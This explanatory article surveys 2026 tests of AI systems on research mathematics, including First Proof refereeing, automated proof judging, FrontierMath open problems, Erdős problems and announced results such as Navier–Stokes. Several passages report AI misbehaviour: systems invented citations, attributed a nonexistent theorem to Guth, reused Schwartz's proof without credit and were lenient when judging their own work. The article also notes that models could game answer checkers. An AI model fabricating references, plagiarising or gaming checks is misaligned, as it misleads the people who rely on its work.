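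3. Between 28 May and 1 June, the organisers ran each system on a fresh rented computer. It got all ten questions at once and had 24 hours to answer. It could fetch papers from the internet, but nobody could prompt it again.
4. The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names such as Ocelot and Badger. Two or three referees read each solution, out of a pool of 30 who met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June.
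5. The referees rated each solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or to be rejected. An editorial board turned their ratings into one verdict, and the top two grades counted as a pass.
6. On 10 June, the organisers published the questions, the human and AI proofs, the referees' reports, the code, the logs and the costs.

A flawed proof passed if it needed minor rather than major revisions. To decide which it needed, referees had to ask whether they would trust a specialist to fix the error without checking the correction.

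Only systems that call publicly available models could enter, so anyone with enough money can repeat the runs. Nature described the test as the first to combine research-level questions, problems outside the training data and formal marking by mathematicians. Tao's *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) uses the test's results as evidence of what AI can do.

### Results of the second batch

The four systems produced 39 solutions. The editors passed 17, asked for major revisions to three and rejected 19. Seven of the ten problems received at least one pass.

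ProofCouncil, a harness by a team based mainly at ETH Zurich, passed on six. It mostly uses GPT-5.5 Pro but can also call Claude and Gemini models. Errors in OpenAI's service stopped it from submitting a seventh solution, which the organisers thought might well have passed. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, with a single prompt, and a harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) each passed on five. Princeton's Momus, which ran into technical faults, passed on one.

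The time people had spent on a problem was a poor predictor of whether AI could solve it. Two mathematicians had spent four to five months on the work that led to Problem 6, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved it for $11. The geometer Larry Guth had spent about two weeks on Problem 4, working on it a third of the time, and no system made substantial progress on it.

Problem 3 shows how the referees treated partial answers. It involves some weights that add up to 1, each with its own coin toss that lands heads with probability p. The total of the weights whose coins land heads is p on average. The problem is to find every p for which the chance that this total reaches p is at least p, whatever the weights.

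Two examples rule out most values of p. With two weights of 1/2 and p between 1/2 and 1, the total reaches p only if both coins land heads, and the chance of that is p², which is less than p. With three weights of 1/3 and p between 1/3 and 1/2, at least two coins must land heads. The chance is 3p² − 2p³, which is also less than p (at p = 0.4 it is 0.352). That leaves the values up to 1/3, along with 1/2 and 1.

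The hard part is the range up to 1/3, where the contributors could prove the claim only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, by connecting it to a conjecture almost 40 years old. ProofCouncil did not find this connection, but it proved the claim for p = 1/k and for p = 2/k with k at least 6. The second family appears to be new, and the referees accepted the solution. They rejected purported proofs of the whole range from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness, which both used results that do not appear in the papers they cited.

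### The third batch and negative marks

For the third batch, contributors could submit questions with proofs of up to 12 pages. The organisers ran five systems between 2 and 5 October, and 30 referees met at Carnegie Mellon University on 8 and 9 October. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the systems:

- GPT-6 Astra, with a single prompt
- Siege, Anthropic's proof-writing workflow for Claude Opus 5.5
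- ProofCouncil, now built mainly on GPT-6 Astra
- MerLean, built on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol
- Humanize, built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run)

First Proof (2026) reported on 14 October that ProofCouncil had solved nine of the ten problems, GPT-6 Astra seven and Humanize none. Every problem was solved by at least one system. The report counted ProofCouncil's nine as two more than in June, a comparison that credits ProofCouncil with the solution it could not submit then.

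This time a wrong proof could lose marks, whereas in June it carried no penalty but used up the referees' time. According to Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and an average of 0.5 or more counted as correct. If a correct proof earns 1 and a wrong one −1, a system that is right with probability q has an expected score of 2q − 1 if it answers and 0 if it doesn't, so it should answer only when it is more likely right than wrong.

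Siege withheld five answers, and three of the five it submitted were correct. GPT-6 Astra answered all ten problems and got seven right, so withholding answers did not make Siege's remaining ones more reliable than Astra's.

Reviewers found major errors in every Humanize proof and judged the system generally weaker than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. That would put it about ten months behind the leading models, whereas Epoch AI had measured a lag of roughly four months for open-weight models on general benchmarks. Humanize is only one entrant, and its harness may have been at fault, so its result is weak evidence about open-weight models as a group. A harness can do worse than one of its own models, as MerLean did when it solved four problems and GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven.

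### What the extra money bought

| Date | System | Solved | Cost | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 | $23 |
| June 2026 | ProofCouncil | 6 | $3,186 | $531 |
| June 2026 | UCLA harness | 5 | $4,799 | $960 |
| June 2026 | Momus | 1 | $1,014 | $1,014 |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | $36 | $5 |
| October 2026 | ProofCouncil | 9 | $1,888 | $210 |
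| October 2026 | Humanize | 0 | About $2,000 | – |

In October, ProofCouncil solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra and cost $1,852 more, or $926 for each extra problem. It solved three problems that Astra missed and missed one that Astra solved. ProofCouncil's total cost of $1,888 would have paid for 52 runs of Astra, but someone would then have had to find the correct proofs among 520 documents. Much of the money spent on a harness goes to this kind of checking.

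Extra spending did not always help. In June, the UCLA harness solved the same five problems as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro but cost 41 times as much. ProofCouncil spent $1,945, or 61% of its bill, on the three problems it attempted but failed to solve. It spent less than $90 on each of four problems it solved.

Even the expensive runs cost much less than a researcher's salary for the weeks that many of these problems took. First Proof still raises the concern that the price of computing could become a barrier to basic research in mathematics.

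### Exposition and credit

Referees also commented on how well each proof was written and whether it credited earlier work. In June a solution could not fail on these points alone, because the organisers told referees to give any correct and comprehensible proof at least "minor revisions".

Problem 2 tested this rule. Its contributor, Richard Schwartz, had recently proved that a paper strip can be made into a smooth Möbius band (a loop with a half twist) only if its length is more than √3 times its width. The problem asked for a proof of the same bound for bands made of flat triangles that may stretch or shrink. All three systems that passed had adapted his published proof. ProofCouncil and the UCLA harness even reused its labels, T, B, D and H, without citing him. One referee, evidently Schwartz himself, called the UCLA omission "pretty shocking". The organisers thought a journal would probably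 have rejected ProofCouncil's version immediately.

Referees repeatedly complained that the systems wrote out routine steps in great detail and rushed through the hard ones. The systems also invented some references. On Problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited one of Guth's own papers for a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, but the paper contains no such theorem.

In October, the referees gave separate marks for correctness, exposition and attribution. They judged the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's. Exposition was weaker, and about a third of ProofCouncil's solutions got a negative average mark for it.

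### Marking without referees

Refereeing takes so much time that some researchers have tried to automate it. In *LemmaBench* (Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat, 2026), a program copies lemmas from mathematics papers posted on the preprint site arXiv in a single week. A language model reads the text before each lemma and adds the definitions and assumptions the lemma needs. A second check removes lemmas that still can't be understood on their own. The model under test gets one attempt to prove each lemma, and a language model marks the proof.

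One lemma, "If F is reciprocal, then G and H are even", cannot be understood without the rest of the paper. In the added context, F is reciprocal if F(x) = F(1/x) for every positive x, G(t) = F(eᵗ), and H(t) = G(t) + 1. The proof then takes one line: G(−t) = F(1/eᵗ) = F(eᵗ) = G(t), and adding 1 keeps the function even. Some lemmas in new papers are this routine, whereas First Proof's contributors choose questions that need an unusual idea.

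A week's papers from August 2025 yielded 376 lemmas, of which about 240 were usable. The best model proved 12.3% of the usable lemmas, and by 2026 the best score had risen to 40.8%. The standard error is about 3 percentage points for a score of 40.8% on 240 lemmas, compared with about 14 points for a score of 70% on ten problems.

The automatic judge's marks are less reliable than a referee's. Experts read 44 proofs from the first round and confirmed 67% to 83% of those the judge had accepted, depending on the model. In that round, a copy of each model judged that model's proofs. If experts confirmed 83% of the accepted proofs behind the 40.8% score, the true score would be about 34%, or somewhat higher if the judge also rejected some correct proofs.

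Combining several judges helps, but requiring more of them to agree also rejects more good proofs. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) describes a test, costing $2.74 in total, in which three cheap models judged 435 AI-written proofs of contest problems. Experts had passed 94 of the proofs. When two of the three judges had to agree, they accepted 77 of the good proofs and 21 bad ones. When all three had to agree, they accepted 55 good proofs and seven bad ones.

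AI systems are especially lenient with their own work. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues had the agents in a harness review their own intermediate results on First Proof's June problems, and the agents rejected three of 831. A fresh copy of the model then reviewed 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20. The team reports that its full harness, which uses a separate verifier, solved nine of the ten October problems, but no referee has marked those proofs, so the score is not comparable with ProofCouncil's nine.

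### Limits of refereed tests

Ten problems are too few to rank similar systems. In October, ProofCouncil and GPT-6 Astra got different results on four problems, and ProofCouncil did better on three of them. Two equally good systems would split four such problems 3–1 or 4–0 more than 60% of the time. Scores from different batches are also hard to compare, because each batch has new problems and the October ones could have longer proofs.

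Contributors and organisers also affect the difficulty. The June screening removed questions that public models could answer quickly from published work, so the models probably did worse than they would have on a random sample of lemmas.

Some verdicts depend on judgement. Referees debated whether one ProofCouncil proof needed major revisions or deserved rejection, because it relied on an unproved claim that they thought was probably true. Howlett gave ProofCouncil's June score as "six or seven" and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's as four to five. The referees came from lists suggested by the problems' authors. First Proof has tested systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies have donated to it without conditions.

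Referees also have to mark every new system's solutions from scratch. In June, thirty referees spent two days on 39 solutions, or about a day and a half of one expert's time per solution. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Howlett that the work was "kind of a painful, thankless task". Since the organisers publish every proof, a company that releases a better model a month later cannot take the same test under the same conditions. It has to wait for the next batch, which First Proof plans for January 2027.

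As in a contest, every question came from someone who had already found at least a partial answer and could write it down in a few pages. Abouzaid and colleagues also point out that finding good conjectures and definitions is at least as important as proving results, and that they have no concrete proposal for testing this ability.

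## Unsolved problems as a controlled test

Unlike First Proof's questions, unsolved problems have no known proof, so a model cannot have memorized one from its training data. Settling an open problem is also itself research, so it is more direct evidence that a model can do research than a high score on questions with known answers.

The drawback of unsolved problems is that they have no answer key. Expert referees could mark each attempt, as they do in First Proof, but most attempts at open problems fail, so the referees would spend nearly all their time on wrong proofs. Researchers have automated the marking in two ways. Some choose problems whose solution is a concrete object, such as a polynomial, that a program can check. Others write the problem in Lean and accept only a formal proof or disproof.

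### Solutions that a program can check

A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. For example, the rows (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1) form a Hadamard matrix of order 4. Until August 2026, nobody had found one of order 668. A program can check a candidate in seconds because it only has to compare 222,778 pairs of rows. Finding one is much harder, since there are 2⁴⁴⁶²²⁴ ways to fill the grid.

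HorizonMath, a benchmark from 2026, has 101 problems of this general kind. The task is to improve on the best known solution, to find an object that may not exist, or to find an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can compute only approximately. For instance, the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … is about 1.644934, and the exact formula is π²/6. According to Epoch AI, HorizonMath accepts a formula if its value matches a high-precision reference value. A model could cheat by submitting the digits themselves, so a language model reads the entries and rejects any that do this.

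A formula that matches numerically may still be wrong. The number e^(π√163) differs from 262,537,412,640,768,744 by less than a trillionth, so the two agree to nearly 30 digits without being equal. HorizonMath therefore treats accepted formulas as conjectures until someone proves them.

The early scores were low. AIgazine reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved half of the easiest problems, which are within human reach, and the other models solved 30%. On the unsolved problems, GPT-5.4 Pro produced two candidate solutions and the other models produced none.

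### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath: Open Problems in January 2026 with 14 problems, and by the end of July it had 50. Mathematicians contributed problems that they wanted to see solved, and Epoch AI wrote a program for each one, called a verifier, to check solutions. For the first set, contributors guessed how long the best-placed mathematician, working full time, would need to have an even chance of solving each problem. Their guesses ranged from a few weeks to ten years.

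Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines four tiers of significance. The examples here come from the first 14 problems.

| Tier | Standard | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | At least ten years old, and at least two teams have worked on it | A graph that improves a bound on certain Ramsey numbers |
| Solid result | A strong researcher would be happy with this as a typical piece of work | A family of surfaces with arbitrarily many singular points |
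| Major advance | People across a broad area, such as number theory, would take note | A polynomial of degree 23 whose symmetries form the group M₂₃ |
| Breakthrough | Most mathematicians would want to know about it | An algorithm that decides whether changing one crossing can untie a knot |

A problem can't be solved if the object it asks for doesn't exist, because a verifier can only check a proposed object. The object may also be too large for the verifier to handle. Epoch AI estimates, from rough guesses about each problem, that at least 10% and probably less than 40% of the problems have no solution that a verifier could accept. A perfect system might therefore solve only 30 to 45 of the 50, and nobody would know whether it had solved every solvable problem.

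One of the problems amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, which says that every smooth space that can be stretched into a four-dimensional sphere is a smooth sphere. Epoch AI included it because mathematicians had no consensus either way. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in December 2026, which would mean that at least this problem's counterexample exists.

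### The first solution

The first problem AI solved came from Will Brian, a mathematician at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte. It concerns hypergraphs, which are sets of points together with some groups of those points. For a given number n, the problem is to build a hypergraph with as many points as possible, each in at least one group, so that no matter which of the groups are selected, at most n points lie in exactly one of the selected groups.

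For n = 2, three points are possible, for example points 1, 2 and 3 with the groups {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}. Picking one group gives a count of 2. Picking two also gives 2, because the point they share no longer counts, and picking all three gives 0. Mathematicians already had a recipe for every n, and the benchmark's task was to find one that improved on it by a constant factor.

Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Brian and Paul Larson posed the question in 2019 and failed several times to answer it. Brian guessed that an expert would need one to three months to solve it. In March 2026 Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro, and Brian confirmed it. He had wondered whether the same approach might work, but it had seemed hard to carry out.

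Epoch AI then gave the problem to other models, four times each. Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* reports that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved it twice and Claude Opus 4.6 solved it once. Three slightly older models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 Thinking, never did. This suggests that the ability was new in early 2026, though a model with a 25% chance of success on each attempt would still fail all four about 32% of the time.

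### Who gets the credit, and which problems count

Epoch AI tried to settle the rules for judging solutions before any arrived. Besiroglu and colleagues listed the circumstances in which an AI solution would count for less: a person had supplied the main idea, an overlooked paper already contained most of the solution, the solution came only from a supercomputer search, or the verifier had accepted something weaker than the contributor intended.

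The hardest question was whom to credit. At first, a problem counted as "solved by AI" only if AI had clearly contributed the core ideas. In August 2026 a team found a polynomial for the group M₂₃ with AI help, and one of its members said it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between human and machine reasoning. Epoch AI therefore credited humans. A day later it provisionally credited AI with the Hadamard matrix of order 668, which three people had found with Claude.

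In September Epoch AI added the label "human + AI" for results that people directed but probably would not have reached without AI. It suggests treating these as AI solutions in a simple count of human and AI solutions. A joint result that would have counted as human under the August rule can therefore count as AI under the September one, so a chart of AI solutions over time depends partly on which rule is used.

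Epoch AI also dropped the knot problem and another one in July because their verifiers would not reliably recognise correct solutions. It dropped a third in September because it was no longer confident that the object the problem asked for was small enough to check.

Two other removals are more awkward, because AI had already produced solutions. In March Epoch AI removed a problem after deciding that no solution to it would be publishable in its own right. In July it removed Brian's hypergraph problem, the first problem AI solved, as not notable enough in hindsight. This was defensible, since the problem dated from 2019 and the lowest tier requires problems to be at least ten years old. But Epoch AI had rated the problems in advance to avoid the suspicion that people downgrade whatever AI achieves. The two removals also make it harder to say how many of the original problems AI has solved.

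According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), the set of problems is fixed, so AI's successes can be counted out of a known total. But Epoch AI stopped showing failed attempts on its website in June, and it gives no percentage scores. Once someone solves a problem, a later model could look up the answer, so the problem is retired. The benchmark can show when a problem in each tier was first solved, but it isn't designed to rank models.

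### The Erdős problems as an informal benchmark

Most open problems require proving or disproving a general statement rather than finding an object that a program can check. The largest collection of such problems to attract AI developers is erdosproblems.com, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester started in 2023. By September 2026 it listed 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) described answers to Erdős's questions as AI's greatest successes in mathematics up to that August.

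The first big claim about the list was wrong. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved them. On his site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. Finding forgotten papers is useful to mathematicians, but it is a different ability from proving something new.

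Early in 2026, Neel Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Erdős problem 281, in number theory. Terence Tao called this "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. Tao also warned that people publicise successes and rarely report failures. To correct for this, Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven built a database of attempts, which put the success rate at 1% to 2%.

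Google DeepMind made a more systematic attempt with Aletheia, the agent it later used on First Proof. Aletheia tried 700 problems that the site listed as open, and experts graded 200 of the answers that looked most promising. They found 137 fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were technically correct but relied on a reading of the question that Erdős could not have meant, often a trivial one. Only 13 answered the intended question.

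Google DeepMind sorted the 13 into four categories:

- new solutions that Aletheia found by itself
- new solutions to one part of a problem with several parts
- solutions that Aletheia found by itself but that someone had already published
- published solutions that Aletheia located in the literature

The first two categories contain five problems and the other two contain eight, so Aletheia produced something new on 0.7% of the 700 problems. Google DeepMind's researchers concluded that these problems had remained open because of obscurity rather than difficulty.

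Bloom has criticised the use of his whole list as a benchmark for much the same reason. The problems vary enormously in difficulty, importance and how hard anyone has tried to solve them. Many of those that AI solved had been forgotten by mathematicians until the website revived them, and their solutions were simple variations on familiar techniques. He makes an exception for a few famous problems, including the unit distance problem (number 90 on his site), which had resisted many serious attempts.

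### Conjectures stated in Lean

In a Lean test of open problems, a model has to prove either the conjecture or its negation, so it can solve the problem even if the conjecture is false. The exceptions are conjectures that can be neither proved nor refuted from Lean's axioms. A test that accepts only a concrete object, by contrast, is impossible to pass if no such object exists.

Besiroglu and colleagues rejected Lean for FrontierMath: Open Problems because it lacked the foundations of many fields and because they feared that models would exploit bugs in it. Google DeepMind was meanwhile maintaining Formal Conjectures, an open-source library of open problems written in Lean. DeepMind's proof-search agent, AlphaProof Nexus, tried all 353 statements from Erdős problems then in the library and settled nine, or 2.5%.

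The nine statements belong to seven problems, because the library splits some problems into parts and includes variants. According to Epoch AI, AlphaProof Nexus clearly resolved only four problems. It settled two of the three parts of one other problem, and only a variant of another.

The seventh depends on what Erdős meant by "density", the share of whole numbers that belong to a set. If the share among the first N numbers approaches a limit as N grows, that limit is the exact density. If it keeps swinging between 20% and 60%, the lower density is 20%, the upper density is 60% and there is no exact density. AlphaProof Nexus disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density. The claim for lower density is still open. A Lean statement can use only one definition, so a person must choose which one matters.

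OEIS Open is a larger set with a similar design. It has 492 conjectures that AI translated into Lean from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a catalogue of number sequences such as the primes. Many of these conjectures may matter to nobody, since they were not selected for importance.

### FrontierMath Erdős

FrontierMath Erdős uses Lean, but Bloom chose its problems by judging which were worth solving. He selected about a tenth of the open problems on his site, requiring at least that a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard.

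He acknowledges that the selection reflects his own taste. The 68 conjectures come from 65 numbered problems. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, so one new insight might settle several. Three of the conjectures concern the number of colours needed to paint the plane so that points exactly one unit apart never have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the number is 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark has one conjecture for each value, so proving one would settle all three.

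GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures when limited to one attempt, $300 and 72 hours on each. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 solved none under the same limits. The gap between Astra and the others is probably real, because Astra solved the same two conjectures every time it tried them again, so an equally capable model would almost certainly have solved them too. If Astra had instead had a 3% chance of solving each conjecture, an equally capable model would have solved none about 13% of the time.

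These are the five conjectures that Astra solved across all of Epoch AI's attempts:

| Problem | Question | Answer | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If all subsets of a set have different sums, must its largest number be at least a fixed fraction of 2ⁿ? | No | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Can a graph need infinitely many colours however close it is to needing only two? | No | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
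| 126 | As a set grows, does the number of primes dividing its pairwise sums outgrow the logarithm of its size? | Yes | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Does a graph with enough edges contain every tree of a given size? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Can the maximum number of edges in a graph that avoids some pattern grow at any rational power from 1 up to 2? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $617 |

### Two of the solutions

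Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} qualifies, because its 16 subsets have the sums 0 to 15. So does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős asked how small the largest number, N, can be in such a set of n numbers.

A counting argument gives a lower limit on N. There are 2ⁿ subsets, and their sums are different whole numbers between 0 and nN, so nN must be at least 2ⁿ − 1, and N at least about 2ⁿ/n. Erdős and Moser improved the limit to a constant times 2ⁿ/√n. Erdős conjectured that N is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The powers of two give a fraction of 1/2, {3, 5, 6, 7} gives 7/16, and in 1998 Tom Bohman lowered the fraction to about 0.22.

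GPT-6 Astra proved that no fixed fraction works, since for any fraction, however small, there is a set that goes below it. The proof builds ever larger matrices whose determinants approach zero and turns them into sets of numbers. It does not show how large a set must be to reach a given fraction, but Bloom thinks a little more work could probably fill this gap.

Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture from 1962, has a much shorter proof. A tree is a connected network with no loops. The conjecture is that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k points, provided n is at least k. The proof counts the same thing in two ways:

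1. List the graph's n points in every possible order, which gives n! lists.
2. For each list, count the edges at the first point, then add up these counts. Each point comes first in (n − 1)! lists, and the edge counts of all the points add up to twice the number of edges, m. The total is 2m(n − 1)!.
3. Suppose the graph does not contain some tree with k points. An induction, which is the real work of the proof, shows that the total is then at most (k − 2)n!.
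4. Therefore 2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!, and dividing by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2.

A graph with more edges than this must therefore contain the tree. Bloom calls the proof "surprisingly short and elegant", and mathematicians had missed it for more than 60 years. He had warned that some problems in the set might have simple solutions. A problem's age and fame are good evidence that people found it hard, but not that its solution needs a new idea.

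### What a solution costs

Epoch AI reported a cost of roughly $20,000 for the official run, or $10,000 for each of the two solutions. That total counts at most $300 per attempt, measured at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI had not published Astra's. Astra's prices turned out to be about double, so the attempts that reached the limit actually cost $545 to $572 each. This puts the whole run at about $37,000, or $18,500 per counted solution.

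Epoch AI corrected the score by counting only solutions that cost $300 or less at Astra's real prices. This excluded the disproof of problem 1, which Astra had found in the official run for $405. With that solution, Astra would have scored 4% instead of 3%.

All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, an average of over $44,000 for each of the five solutions. Astra had already found three of them in the official run, so the later attempts added only two, at roughly $90,000 to $100,000 each. The 14 successful attempts cost less than $4,600 in total, so about 98% of the money went on failures. The $363 price for the Erdős–Sós conjecture leaves out the failed attempts, which have to be paid for because nobody knows in advance which attempt will succeed.

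Repeated attempts did not help with most of the problems. Astra made 172 attempts at 56 of the unsolved conjectures and solved none. If its average chance of success per attempt had been 2%, the probability of solving none would have been only about 3%. More attempts at the same budget would therefore probably add few solutions, although larger budgets or a better harness might add more.

Other people were making faster progress. According to Epoch AI, 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. So a quarter of the conjectures, which Bloom had chosen for their difficulty, were solved in about two months. The benchmark score measures what a model can do alone for $300 per problem, which is much less than what AI can do with an AI company's resources.

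These solutions will also end up in the training data of later models. Epoch AI plans to leave out any conjecture solved before a model's training data ends, and to compare all models on the rest. With 17 removed, 51 conjectures would remain, and they would be harder on average than the original set.

### Results that earn no credit

Some results that mathematicians value earn no credit on either kind of test. One is a proof that an unsolved problem is at least as hard as a famous one. The Collatz conjecture, for example, says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and tripled and increased by one when odd. A model that showed that one of the Erdős conjectures implied the Collatz conjecture would score zero, even though mathematicians would often accept that as the final result on the problem.

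The restriction to checkable objects leaves out even more. Dan Romik, who helped to select the problems, points out in his commentary for Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* that a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis would fit the format but a proof would not. FrontierMath: Open Problems therefore cannot include proofs like the one Alpöge found with Claude, which is one of AI's most important results.

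Neither format requires a model to build a theory, a set of new concepts that changes how mathematicians understand a subject. In the same commentary, Bloom compares existing mathematics to a spiky shape with many gaps between the spikes. AI has been good at filling the gaps by connecting known ideas, and he wants to know whether it can extend the outer boundary. A score can't measure this, so experts have to read each solution and judge whether its methods are new and whether they solve other problems, which may take years.

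The tests also supply the questions, so they don't measure the ability to come up with good ones. Adamczewski and Bloom note that Erdős was as famous for his questions as for his theorems. Daniel Litt, another mathematician who selected problems for Epoch AI, says that in his own research, finding the right lemma to prove is often much harder than proving it.

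## Open problems solved outside any benchmark

AI's best-known mathematical results of 2026 came from companies and individual mathematicians working outside benchmarks. They chose the problems, ran the models however they liked and announced what worked. The table lists the main results.

| Announced | Result | System | Human share | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Unit distance conjecture disproved | Internal OpenAI model | Outside mathematicians wrote a companion paper | Mathematicians, later Lean |
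| 19 July | Jacobian conjecture disproved | Claude Fable 5 | A mathematician suggested the problem and another worked with the model | Direct calculation, Lean |
| 1 August | Ten results | Early version of GPT-6 Astra | People prepared the papers with the model | Lean |
| 8 September | Breakdown in the Navier–Stokes equations | Internal OpenAI model, about 10,000 agents | Staff chose the problem and passed ideas between groups of agents | Lean |
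| 6 October | Results on 372 problems | Internal OpenAI model | Mostly one prompt per result | Lean for 42% |
| 26 October | Local smoothing conjecture proved | OpenAI models | – | Lean |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis proved | Internal Claude models | Levent Alpöge guided the approach | Lean |
| 4 December | Exotic four-dimensional spheres constructed | Internal OpenAI model | – | Lean for the main result |

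### Counterexamples in May and July

A row of n points, each one unit from the next, has n − 1 pairs exactly one unit apart, and a square grid has almost 2n. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement does much better. For any fixed δ above zero, he expected the number of pairs to stay below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough. OpenAI's model found an infinite family of arrangements that break this limit. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the mathematician Will Sawin later showed that some arrangements have at least n^1.014 pairs. Even with 10¹⁰⁰ points, that is only about 25 pairs per point, but it disproves the conjecture because the limit was supposed to hold for every fixed δ above zero.

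OpenAI sent the proof privately to independent mathematicians, who wrote a 19-page companion paper. Within a week, people had adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about maps given by polynomial formulas. For example, the map (x, y) → (x + y², y) can be undone by another polynomial map, (u, v) → (u − v², v). The first map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how much it stretches area near each point, is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that any polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere can be undone by another polynomial map.

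Alpöge's map works in three dimensions. Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends three different points to the same point, so it has no inverse. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports that Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested the problem to Alpöge, and that a Lean check was complete by the next morning. Anyone can verify the example by multiplying out the determinant and substituting the three points. Terence Tao (July 2026) wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. The map extends to a counterexample in every higher dimension by leaving the extra coordinates unchanged, but it does not settle the two-dimensional case.

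### The Navier–Stokes result

OpenAI followed its ten August results with a much more famous problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians did not know whether speeds in a smooth three-dimensional flow could grow without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000.

The official Navier–Stokes problem offers four statements, and proving any one of them settles it. Under statements A and B, a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth. Under C and D, a fluid can break down when some smooth force acts on it. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof of C and D, in which a fluid starts at rest and forms a shrinking, ever faster vortex. The proof does not settle whether a fluid can break down with no outside force.

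The force makes the problem easier, but not trivial. We can put any flow into the equations, and whatever fails to cancel is the force needed to produce that flow. It is therefore easy to write down a flow that speeds up without limit if the force may also grow without limit. It is hard to find one whose enormous terms cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth.

OpenAI started work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that others had solved two Millennium problems. About 100 agents first spent roughly 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, and showed that an unforced flow of such a fluid can break down. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once, and it found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise the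 proof in Lean.

### From October to December

In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about waves. A circular ripple moving inwards is tall for a moment when it reaches the centre, then spreads out again. Roughly, the conjecture is that waves can focus sharply at one instant but cannot stay focused, so they are smoother on average over a short time than at a single instant. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), its models found the proof on 18 October and put it into Lean the next day. The conjecture implies two other central conjectures, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, in every dimension.

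The Riemann hypothesis is that all nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function have real part 1/2. These zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. OpenAI's October release had already ruled out zeros with real part above 7/8. Ignoring smaller factors, this means that the usual estimate of the number of primes below 10²⁴ is off by at most about 10²¹. If the hypothesis is true, the error is at most about 10¹².

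Alpöge's proof, released on 20 November, filled 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody could read that much, but somebody who trusts Lean only has to read the statement. In Mathlib it is this:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

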